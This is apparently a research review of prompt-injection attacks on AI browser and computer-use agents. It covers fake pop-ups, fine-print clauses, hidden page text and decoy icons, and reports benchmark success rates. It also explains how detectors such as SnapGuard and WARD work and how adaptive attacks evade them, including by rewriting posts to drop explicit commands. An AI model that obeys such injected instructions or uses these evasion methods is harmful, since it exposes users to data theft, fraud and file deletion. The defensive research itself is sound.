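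Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January 2026. OpenAI replied that it was researching prompt injection, that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and that the same protections now covered browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. SecurityWeek nevertheless describes the findings as unpatched, and it's unclear whether the attacks still worked after the updates. OpenAI had already announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August.

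These were demonstrations by researchers, who gave no success rates, and there are no known victims. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes the WhatsApp messages as harm to users, which could suggest that criminals had used the attack.

### Why phones are different

A script in a web page can rewrite the rest of the page, for example by adding an invisible form field or drawing a pop-up over the text. Android isolates apps so that one can't do this to another. That isolation doesn't protect an agent that opens a malicious page in the phone's browser, because the attacker controls that page.

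Jin and colleagues compare the remaining routes by the permission they require, how reliably an agent's screenshots would capture the content, and how much text would fit. A floating window over other apps would be ideal for a pop-up, but an app needs a special permission to display one, which Android doesn't grant by default. An app can also imitate another app's name and icon, but this affects only which app the agent opens.

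A notification needs no such permission, but its banner disappears quickly and holds very little text. If the banner is visible for $d$ seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every $T$ seconds, the chance of capturing it is about

$$\min(1, d/T).$$

If an agent took a screenshot every fifteen seconds, a five-second notification banner would appear in about a third of them. An attacker could send several notifications, but each would have room for only a short instruction. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues did not test notifications, though they cite earlier research that used them to attack phone agents.

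They concentrated on two routes that keep the content on the screen for longer. Of the 83 attacks in their benchmark, 44 use text in an email, message or social media post, and 39 use a fake dialog box in a repackaged app, which is a copy of an app that the attacker has altered and the user has installed. The dialog is the nearest equivalent to a web pop-up, and the attacker can make it look like a request from the phone itself. The researchers used full administrative access to an emulated phone to place this content, so their experiment, like *AdInject*, doesn't test how difficult delivery would be.

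### How much injected text is on the web?

In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks published an analysis of injected prompts it had detected on live websites. The analysis describes twelve cases in detail and breaks down all the detections by delivery method.

| Where or how the prompt appears | Share of detections (%) |
|---|---|
| Visible plain text | 37.8 |
| Inside HTML attributes | 19.8 |
| Display switched off by style rules | 16.9 |
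| Size set to zero | 6.5 |
| Same colour as the background | 4.9 |
| Positioned off the screen | 3.5 |
| Other | 10.6 |

Visible text is the largest single category, but the four methods that keep text off the screen together account for 46.7 per cent.

The most common aim of the prompts, at 28.6 per cent, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. One page contained an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 per cent and attempts at unauthorised transactions 6.2 per cent. One of the payment cases, a site selling running shoes, also appears in Zscaler's list of linked websites, so the two reports partly cover the same campaign.

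The firm concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. Its data shows attempts but contains little information about which prompts succeeded. The firm also does not publish how many detections it made or how many pages it examined, so the percentages cannot show how often an agent would encounter an injected prompt.

Google searched more systematically in a study published in April 2026, using Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injections. This mostly found articles about prompt injection, so it then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place in its document, and people checked the results.

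The remaining cases included pranks, instructions to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, including one that tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts to steal data and some to delete a user's files. Most were simple and looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

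Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether that means a handful of extra pages or thousands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found ten live prompts with aims such as financial fraud and the theft of access keys.

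### Pop-ups and policy text in the field

The reports by Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Google describe no confirmed case of criminals targeting agents with a pop-up or with an instruction in a privacy policy or terms of service. They also do not describe an attacker breaking into someone else's site to plant a prompt.

The closest cases are two visible page footers in Palo Alto Networks' collection. The footer of a site imitating a betting company contained an instruction for AI systems to recommend the site as the only trusted source. A copyright notice at the end of a page on a personal website contained a prompt that the firm classifies as an attempt to obtain sensitive information, such as a company's contact data. Both count as fine-print injections, but neither resembles the airline attack, and there is no evidence that either worked.

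Nine of the firm's twelve detailed cases rely on text that the page doesn't display, as do both of Zscaler's campaigns. Attackers may prefer such text because most AI systems that read the web process pages as text, or because they can still use the visible page to deceive people, as on the fake library site. These cases provide little evidence about attacks on computer-use agents, which never receive undisplayed text.

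Google's search was also poorly suited to finding pop-ups and policy clauses. It began by looking for telltale phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, which a convincing policy clause doesn't need. It also examined text, so it would miss an instruction that appears only in an image. Criminals could be using pop-ups or fine print without appearing in these figures.

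## How often are current agents fooled?

The rates of 86 per cent for pop-ups and 18 to 74 per cent for fine print describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Newer results vary widely. In a comparison from October 2026, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic clicked a malicious pop-up in 5.4 and 2.3 per cent of runs, respectively, while another model from the same year clicked in 63.1 per cent. Even for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, published rates range from 1.9 to 94 per cent because the testers counted different things.

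### Four channels on the same agents

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, gave agents ordinary tasks on nine imitation websites, including versions of Facebook, Walmart and Slack. Each run also had a harmful objective, such as sending an unauthorised message or changing an account setting. The attacker could put a lure on the page in four ways:

- ordinary page text, such as a community post or support message in the site's own style
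- a pop-up over the page, usually presented as a required verification or security check
- a side notice, which claims that the page is out of date but leaves the rest of it usable
- an advertisement offering a shortcut or an assistant for the task

The lure contained a button or link to another page on the same site, where more text urged the agent to finish the attacker's objective. A program inspected the website at the end of the run. An attack counted as successful only if the objective was complete and the agent had not undone it.

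A small language model revised the attack based on earlier runs. It changed the lure's position or timing if the agent had not seen the lure, the wording and appearance if the agent had seen it without clicking, and the later instructions if the agent had clicked without finishing. All eight agents received the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and each did 100 runs per website. In the table, the first number is the percentage of runs in which the agent clicked the lure, and the second is the percentage in which the attack succeeded.

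| Model | Ordinary text | Pop-up | Side notice | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.3 / 38.9 | 83.3 / 42.3 | 89.3 / 39.3 | 56.3 / 29.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.4 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 0.0 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4 / 9.8 | 75.8 / 14.0 | 80.6 / 24.5 | 58.0 / 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 14.6 / 6.3 | 69.7 / 18.6 | 42.6 / 13.2 | 34.8 / 14.1 |
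| Qwen3-VL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.2 / 8.0 | 40.1 / 9.1 | 15.0 / 1.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 69.2 / 15.4 | 45.6 / 8.4 | 49.5 / 7.4 | 54.3 / 6.6 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.0 / 29.6 | 63.1 / 37.9 | 59.9 / 37.4 | 55.9 / 38.1 |

Both American companies' models have improved a lot. Sonnet 4.5 clicked pop-ups in three-quarters of runs, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in about one in forty. Sonnet 5.5's 2.2 per cent rate for ordinary text included no recorded clicks, presumably because the agent sometimes acted on the text directly instead of following the link.

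Newer models are not always more resistant, however. GLM-5V-Turbo, released in 2026, did what the attacker wanted about as often as GPT-4o and far more often than the older GLM-4.6V-Flash. GLM-4.6V-Flash clicked pop-ups in 45.6 per cent of runs but rarely finished the attacker's task, perhaps because it sometimes resisted after the click or because it is less skilled at long tasks.

Across all eight models, pop-ups had the highest click rate, at 52.4 per cent, followed by side notices at 47.0, advertisements at 34.6 and ordinary text at 25.8. The channels differed much less in completed attacks. With each model counted equally, pop-ups and side notices both succeeded in about 16 per cent of runs, and ordinary text and advertisements in 12 to 13 per cent. Many agents that clicked a pop-up abandoned the attacker's path afterwards.

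Huang and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 20.4 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for an attacker that chose its attacks at random. Both figures include attacks in which the attacker adds text to the user's request, which a website can't do. Those attacks worked on GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5 per cent of runs and on Sonnet 5.5 in 39.8 per cent. They account for almost all of the two models' overall rates of 9.7 and 15.2 per cent, which are therefore a poor guide to how often pop-ups succeed.

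A more capable attacker might fool the newest models more often than these low rates suggest. The language model that rewrote the attacks was small, with about nine billion parameters, and could change only certain features of each attack. An attacker that also knows which defence it faces, as in the adaptive attacks of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, has a further advantage. The agents could not leave the website they were working on, so the experiment did not test whether a lure could send them to a site the attacker controls.

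### Pop-ups written for the task

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tested agents with pop-ups that they could trust or reject, using a language model to tailor each pop-up to what the agent was doing at the time. The agents worked from screenshots on 50 desktop tasks, with three runs of each. The attack on a task counted as successful if the agent chose the trusting button in at least one run.

By that measure, the attack succeeded on 94 per cent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 92 to 100 per cent for six open models. Combining models gave little protection. When a planning model handed subtasks to a second model that operated the screen, the attack still succeeded on 86 to 100 per cent of tasks.

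Counting the best of three runs makes the rates look higher than the risk in a single run. Let $R_k$ be the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds at least once in $k$ runs, and $r$ the average success rate of a single run. Then

$$\frac{R_k}{k} \le r \le R_k.$$

The rate for a single run equals $R_k$ if the same tasks fail every time, and $R_k/k$ if no task fails more than once. The single-run rate is therefore between 15 and 44 per cent for Opus 4.5, and between 31 and 94 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's click rate of 75.8 per cent in *ANGLER* is within its range, although the pop-ups and tasks were different. Neither Sonnet 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol was run on the test with task-fitting pop-ups, so they might do worse on it than in *ANGLER*.

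*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also found that attacks work better when they resemble the task. Its 306 test cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. About three-quarters use pop-up advertisements on the first three sites, and the others use emails or chat messages. The attacker knows nothing about the user's request or the agent's software. The attacker tries to make the agent do more than click, for instance find a file with bank details and use it to fill in a form.

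Agents are easier to trick into writing an email for an attacker when they are already writing emails for the user. In an experiment presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Cao and colleagues varied only how closely the malicious task was related to the user's. Agents attempted the malicious task in 16.67 per cent of cases when the user wanted emails summarised, and in 96.67 per cent when the user wanted replies written.

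The timing of an attack made little difference in *VPI-Bench*, but in the earlier pop-up experiment, agents clicked somewhat less often when pop-ups appeared only after the seventh step. Perhaps a record of normal steps makes an agent less likely to click a distracting button, but no less likely to follow an injected task that fits what it is already doing.

In Cao and colleagues' main results, browser-use agents were fooled up to 100 per cent of the time on individual platforms, and computer-use agents up to 51 per cent. The paper uses these terms differently from most of the work described so far. Its computer-use agents can reach the user's files and run programs, while its browser-use agents are confined to the web, even if they work from screenshots. The maximum rates do not show how often agents are fooled on a typical website. They also describe older models, as the Claude agents in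 the test ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

### Attempts and completed attacks

An agent that tries to follow a malicious instruction may still fail because the task is too hard for it. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They connected a virtual desktop computer to imitations of a discussion forum, a workplace chat service and a file-sharing site, and combined nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals to make 864 test cases. In a typical case, the user wants to install software, and a forum comment mixes real installation steps with an instruction to delete a system folder.

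The attacker could write only where a site normally accepts text. The researchers excluded pop-ups because they considered it unrealistic for an outsider to add one to a well-run platform. Their results therefore apply to comments, messages and shared files. For the main test, they placed each agent directly on the page with the injection, ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

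| Agent | Attempted (%) | Succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 64.4 | 42.9 |
| Operator, every request approved | 47.8 | 30.9 |
| Operator, with its checks | 14.1 | 7.6 |

The gap between attempts and successes was widest for file theft. On the forum and the file-sharing site, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in at least half of the cases but never succeeded, apparently because it could not complete all the steps. On the chat service, where an agent only has to send the contents to someone, it succeeded in 26.7 per cent of cases.

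Attacks can succeed more often on more capable agents, because these agents are less likely to fail before completing the harmful goal. Liao, Jones and colleagues selected the 50 cases on which earlier agents had done worst and tested newer models from the start of the task, so they had to find the injected page themselves. The attack succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50 per cent of cases, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60 per cent, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 83 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the injected page in 15 cases and to complete the harmful goal in another seven. Opus 4.5 failed in these ways in only three cases, and it recognised the attack in only three more.

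With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell back to 50 per cent. It recognised the injection in 25 cases and carried out the harmful goal in the other 25, so every attack it failed to recognise succeeded. The conference abstract by Liao, Jones and colleagues gives an older maximum of 50 per cent for these end-to-end tests, but the 83 per cent for Opus 4.5 supersedes it.

These percentages don't estimate an agent's average risk, because the researchers picked the 50 cases for their difficulty. When they placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly on the injected page, the attack succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 42.9 per cent of the full set.

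### Errors without a malicious instruction

An attacker can also misdirect a click without telling the agent to do anything. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added harmless icons from real interfaces to 885 screenshots, each paired with an instruction and a correct place to click. A language model proposed decoys that the agent might confuse with the correct item, and a program placed them without covering that item or copying it too closely. If the agent still clicked correctly, the researchers added more icons, for up to five rounds with three attempts in each.

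After five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had missed its target at least once on 22 per cent of the screenshots that it handled correctly without decoys. With randomly chosen and placed icons, the figure was about 3 per cent. Sonnet clicked a decoy on 15 per cent of the screenshots. The rate after a single round was 7 per cent, and much of the effect therefore came from repeated attempts. Several open models did worse, and GUI-Owl-7B missed its target on about half of the screenshots.

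The 2024 experiment suggested that agents click a pop-up because of its text, since they almost never clicked blank ones. Yang and colleagues showed that a picture can be enough if it looks like what the agent needs. But the attacker has to know the user's next step, the contents of the screen and the position of the correct item. The test also used still images, so a wrong click had no consequences and the agent had no chance to notice its mistake.

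Ordinary interruptions can cause errors even when no attacker is involved. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding nine everyday problems to tasks from OSWorld, including pop-ups, lost network connections and changes of screen resolution. Pop-ups reduced the share of tasks completed from 24.2 to 10.3 per cent for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 8.1 to 5.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents sometimes clicked a pop-up even though the button they needed was in full view.

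Training can recover some of this loss. Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further on disturbed screens and added a second model to watch for unexpected changes. The combined system completed 21.5 per cent of tasks with pop-ups and 27.8 per cent without them. All the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025 and completed few tasks to begin with, so the effect may be larger or smaller for stronger agents. A fall in completed tasks during an attack is not enough to show that the agent obeyed the attacker. In *ANGLER*, the average share of user tasks completed fell from 61.9 to 44.4 per cent under attack, and some of that fall may have happened because the attack disrupted the agents without controlling them.

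### What developers publish

AI developers test their own models against prompt injection and report some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat compared what the large American developers had published by spring 2026. Only Anthropic's card, for Claude Opus 4.8, had figures for agents that operate a screen. It had separate tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Google's card for its Gemini 3 models had no injection benchmark.

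Attack success rates depend heavily on safeguards, the extra software that checks what the model reads or does. For browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and calculated what share of all the attacks a model encountered succeeded.

| Model | Model alone (%) | Older safeguards (%) | Improved safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
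| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

With the improved safeguards, the four models differ by only one percentage point. The safeguards around a model therefore mattered more here than the choice of model. A business that builds its own agent on one of these models may not have the same safeguards.

Results for computer use looked much worse. VentureBeat, citing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reports that a single attack on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. The 78.6 and 57.1 per cent figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the graphical-interface test may have covered as few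 as 14 scenarios.

As with repeated pop-ups within one task, the successes add up more slowly than they would if attempts were independent, here because scenarios differ. If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario $i$, the expected share of $n$ scenarios that the attacker breaks within $k$ attempts is

$$R_k = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k.$$

Repeated attacks soon succeed in the weak scenarios but rarely in those where $p_i$ is near zero. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows the same pattern in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, while ten attempts produced at least one success 33.6 per cent of the time and a hundred attempts 63 per cent. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 per cent.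 An attacker who can try many wordings or reach many users benefits from the weak cases.

VentureBeat gives an attack success rate of 31 per cent for browser use with Opus 4.8 before safeguards. Opus 4.8 was not necessarily weaker than Opus 4.5, whose rate was 8.0 per cent, because the two rates may have been counted differently. Anthropic may have counted every environment in which at least one attack succeeded, in which case 31 per cent would be 40 of the test's 129 environments. Counting individual attacks would normally give a lower rate.

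Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to its system card, the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

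The article's title overstates the result. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. They are Anthropic's own scenarios, and outsiders may think of attacks that the company didn't. If the safeguards were on, the result describes the whole product and doesn't show that the model resists attacks by itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since introduced newer flagship models, and Opus 5's results can't be assumed to apply to them.

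Developers' figures are also of little use for judging pop-ups or fine print in particular. One of Anthropic's system cards divides its injection results into tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, with no heading for pop-ups or fine print. An overall browser rate can be low even if one kind of attack works fairly often, as long as that kind is a small part of the test.

### One model, six rates

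Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in four of these sources, which makes it possible to see how much the method of counting matters.

| Test | What counts as success | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* | Trusting click on a pop-up in at least one of three runs | 94 |
| *ANGLER*, pop-ups | Click on the pop-up's button or link | 75.8 |
| *RedTeamCUA*, 50 selected cases | Harmful goal completed | 60 |
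| *ANGLER*, pop-ups | Attacker's objective complete at the end of the run | 14.0 |
| Anthropic, browser, model alone | Share of attacks encountered | 13.8 |
| Anthropic, browser, improved safeguards | Share of attacks encountered | 1.9 |

The two rates from *ANGLER*, 75.8 and 14.0 per cent, come from the same runs and differ only because one is based on clicks and the other on completed objectives. Anthropic's two rates likewise come from tests that differ only in their safeguards. Rates from different sources are harder to compare because the tasks and attacks also differ.

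Which of two models is more resistant can depend on the test. Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5 against task-fitting pop-ups, with an attack success rate of 44 per cent compared with 94, but worse in the selected cases of *RedTeamCUA*, with 83 per cent compared with 60. Part of the reason is that ten of Sonnet 4.5's *RedTeamCUA* runs ended abruptly, which prevented harm but isn't evidence that the model resisted the attack.

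The click rate is the better guide to risk when a single click can start a download or approve a payment. For an attack that needs many steps, the completion rate is more informative, though it may rise as agents become more capable.

### Fine print on newer models

None of these benchmarks puts an instruction in a privacy policy or terms of service, so none repeats the fine-print study with 2026 models. The closest match is the set of attacks in *ANGLER* that appear as ordinary page text, visible and written in the site's own style. These attacks never succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol and succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2.2 per cent of runs.

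Given these results, the newest models would probably also resist fine print better than the models of early 2025 did. The results don't show how often fine print would fool them, because a community post doesn't interrupt the task as a policy window does. The fine-print attack also led agents to another website, which the agents in *ANGLER* could not visit. A well-written policy clause could be harder to resist than a stray post, since agents in *VPI-Bench* accepted a malicious request far more readily when it resembled their task.

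## Why do filters miss malicious pop-ups and fine print?

Success rates like those in Anthropic's system cards show whether a safeguard helps, but not how it works or which attacks it misses. Academic researchers have described several filters in more detail. Some inspect the page, some inspect the action the agent is about to take, and some are extra text in the agent's prompt. The best of them catch almost all older test attacks, but most miss nearly every ordinary-looking notice whose button opens a malicious link.

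### What a page reveals about an attack

An agent that books flights or fills in forms often has to deal with log-in windows, cookie notices, security checks and terms of service to finish its task. A pop-up, a password request or a Continue button is therefore not evidence of an attack.

This puts a limit on any filter. Let $r$ be the share of malicious pages it flags and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of harmless pages it flags. Whatever rule the filter uses,

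$$r - f \le d,$$

where $d$ measures how much malicious and harmless pages differ in the information that the filter receives. It is 1 if the two kinds never look alike to the filter and 0 if they are indistinguishable. At 0, a filter that catches 90 per cent of attacks also flags 90 per cent of harmless pages. An attacker reduces $d$ by copying ordinary notices. A designer can increase it by giving the filter more to work with.

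*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that the paper's own detector missed. A user wanted the first ten used city bikes under 200 euros in Berlin from Kleinanzeigen, a German classifieds site. The attacker added a box styled as a search aid, with ten invented listings in the format the user had asked for. The box looked like the summaries that shopping sites often display and gave the agent no instructions, and the detector labelled the page harmless. The researchers note that a stricter detector would probably catch more such boxes but would also flag more genuine ones.

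A screenshot doesn't show who supplied a window or where its button leads. A filter that receives only the image therefore can't tell an airline's own sign-in window from an exact copy in an advertising slot.

Page code contains the address a button leads to, but it can lack the words of a notice that the page displays as a picture. An unfamiliar address is also weak evidence of an attack, because many genuine sites send visitors to another company to sign in or pay. Some filters may receive only part of the code. For example, WARD's software extracts the page's text and keeps the names of the tags around it. Link addresses are stored inside the tags, so the detector probably never receives them.

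Fine print is also hard to filter because genuine policies are full of instructions and requests for data. They direct readers to other websites to opt out of tracking, and may ask for proof of identity before releasing someone's records. If a filter accepts such sentences to avoid flagging honest policies, it will also pass a malicious clause written in the same style.

Length makes this worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested detectors on separate pieces of text, and a combination of five detectors wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of harmless comments and issue reports. A page in that collection had 6.7 such pieces on average. If the errors are independent, the combination would flag

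$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 0.155$$

of harmless pages, or about 15 per cent. On text from website interfaces, the rate was only 1.33 per cent per piece. Even so, a privacy policy of 50 paragraphs would set off an alarm about half the time, if its paragraphs were no more suspicious than ordinary interface text.

### Detectors that read the text

Liu and colleagues compared six text detectors and six image detectors, including one combined detector of each type. Among the text detectors, known-answer detection gives a language model a secret string to repeat, followed by the web text. If the model fails to repeat the string, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text. PromptArmor prompts GPT-4o to judge whether the text contains a malicious instruction. Embedding-T turns the text into a list of numbers and applies a classifier trained on labelled examples. PromptGuard and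 DataSentinel are language models trained further for detection, DataSentinel against a simulated attacker.

All of the detectors missed nearly all of the text from the 2024 pop-ups. PromptArmor, the best single detector, flagged 0.9 per cent of 216 samples, and the combination of detectors flagged 1.4 per cent. Yet PromptArmor caught 96 per cent of the instructions from *VPI-Bench*'s pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly. The 2024 pop-ups also contain a direct instruction, but Liu and colleagues think the surrounding text obscured it.

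Some filters depend on explicit commands to detect attacks. In a simple adaptive attack, researchers rewrote malicious forum posts by hand, keeping the aim but removing the direct instructions, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70 to 36 per cent. Training on one kind of attack also didn't help much with others. After training on malicious forum posts, Embedding-T caught 90 per cent of such posts but none of the other attacks.

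### Detectors that look at the page

GPT-4o did better with a screenshot than with the page's text, flagging 75 per cent of the 2024 pop-ups and only 0.3 per cent of harmless screenshots. Combining all five image detectors raised the detection rate to 85 per cent, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 17 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that pop-ups are easier to detect in images because they visibly change the page. That change helps detection only if the harmless pages in the test lack similar windows.

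Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built a much cheaper image filter with two checks. The first measures how varied the screenshot is. At each pixel, the software calculates how sharply the brightness changes, written $\lVert \nabla x \rVert$, and then takes the variance of these values over the whole image:

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla x \rVert^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla x \rVert\right]\right)^2.$$

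A busy page with photographs and small type has a high $\phi$, and a large plain box lowers it. In the researchers' examples, two harmless images scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard flags any image that scores below 4,450, a threshold meant to keep false alarms from this check to 5 per cent.

The second check extracts the visible text twice, once from the original image and once after inverting its near-white areas to bring out faint letters. It then searches for phrases containing a request to click, enter a password, follow a link or ignore earlier instructions.

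SnapGuard detected 70 per cent of the 2024 pop-ups and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o detected 84 per cent of the pop-ups with no false alarms. SnapGuard did better overall because it caught many attacks that subtly changed images, which GPT-4o almost always missed, and it took 1.8 seconds per image instead of 14.5. SnapGuard checks for a plain window and a request to sign in. Both are more common in the attacks that Du and colleagues collected, but neither establishes that a page is malicious.

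WARD is a small model that uses much more information. It receives the user's task, the screenshot and the page text, then writes out its reasoning and labels the page malicious or benign. Cao, Chen and colleagues trained it on 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. About half were harmless, and many of these had a harmless message in the same kind of pop-up, banner or comment as the attacks. This should stop the model from treating every pop-up as malicious.

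The researchers then prepared WARD for attacks on the detector itself. They added examples in which the page claims to have passed a security check. They also had Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly rewrite attacks until they got past the detector, then trained the detector further on the successful ones. In the final test, the attacker had up to ten attempts per page and evaded the two versions of WARD on 3.1 and 5.6 per cent of pages. But the attacker was the same Gemini model, using the same procedure as in training.

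WARD detected every attack in four outside collections, including 2,682 screenshots with pop-ups. No attack succeeded when the researchers connected it to agents on *VPI-Bench*, which some of the researchers had helped create. On ordinary tasks in WebArena, a collection of imitation websites, it raised false alarms on 0.2 to 0.35 per cent of steps.

General-purpose models did almost as well on the old pop-ups. When prompted to detect attacks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each flagged more than 99 per cent of them. They did worse on Cao, Chen and colleagues' own test pages, half of which were harmless. The published accuracy figures imply that Sonnet wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the harmless pages, GPT-5.4 about 5 per cent and WARD about 1 per cent.

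### Filters that check the agent's behaviour

DeAction, the system in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), checks each action before the agent carries it out. A guard model takes the screenshot, the user's task, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action as input, and classifies whether the action serves the task. If the action doesn't, the guard model returns a description of the problem, including any injected instruction detected and the expected harm. The agent then proposes new actions until one passes or it reaches the retry limit.

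A guard can check whether a click serves the user's task instead of judging whether the page is malicious. Turning on notifications doesn't help someone looking for a television, even if the notice is genuine. But when signing in appears necessary to continue, clicking the sign-in button seems to serve the task, and the guard's screenshot doesn't show where the button leads.

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) changes only the agent's prompt. It adds a few worked examples in which an agent considers the risks on the screen before planning its next action, recognises a deceptive element and ignores it. On fixed attacks, this reduced successful pop-up attacks by 91.2 per cent and form-field attacks by at least 60.1 per cent, with little effect on harmless tasks. The examples worked far better than telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, which Zhang and colleagues had found almost useless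 in 2024. They may work by showing the agent what to look for, in which case they could be less useful against attacks unlike those in the examples.

### Ordinary notices with concealed destinations

Most of these tests use attacks that were not tailored to the filter, and many of the pages state the attacker's goal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues designed AdaptiveVPI, the benchmark in their 2026 paper, to remove both of these advantages for the filter. Its pop-ups look like everyday requests, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can revise them.

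The benchmark covers ten websites, including Walmart, Airbnb and BBC News, with one user task for each, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. It includes six pop-ups: two security checks, two sign-in prompts, and two requests for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension. Each pop-up has a title, a short text and one button.

The button leads to a file download, a sign-in form on the attacker's page, or a request there to grant access. The pop-up's wording mentions none of these, and the same notice can lead to any of the three. This gives 18 combinations for each website, or 180 pages. Separate sets for browser-use and computer-use agents bring the total to 360.

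The researchers measured three stages of an attack.

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or interacts in some other way there.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the access.

Only actions before the filter's first alarm count towards engagement and compromise. A download starts with the first click and involves no further page, so download runs count only towards compromise.

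With SnapGuard, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7 per cent of the relevant runs but never interacted with it, because the page was so plain that SnapGuard stopped the run there. SnapGuard did little to stop downloads. Its overall compromise rate of 24.3 per cent implies that the attack still succeeded in about 73 per cent of the download runs, compared with about 89 per cent without a filter.

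Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. The researchers ran each page three times per filter. For the adaptive attack, a second copy of the model revised the pop-up's words and the page backgrounds. It received a description of the filter and, after each attempt, the filter's response. It had up to ten attempts, counting the original page, and could not change the user's task or the button's destination. The researchers then tested the selected page in three new runs. The table gives the compromise rate in per cent.

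| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | n/a | 92.0 | n/a |
| WARD, smaller version | 88.7 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| Embedding-T (text) | 89.3 | 94.3 | n/a | n/a |
| Embedding-I (image) | 89.3 | 95.6 | 92.0 | 96.9 |
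| LLaVA with a detection prompt | 89.3 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 95.9 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Prompt to ignore pop-ups | 91.9 | 94.8 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

Two other warning prompts, not shown in the table, also failed to lower the compromise rate. Across all the defences, adaptive attacks compromised an average of 92.0 per cent of browser-use runs and 91.9 per cent of computer-use runs.

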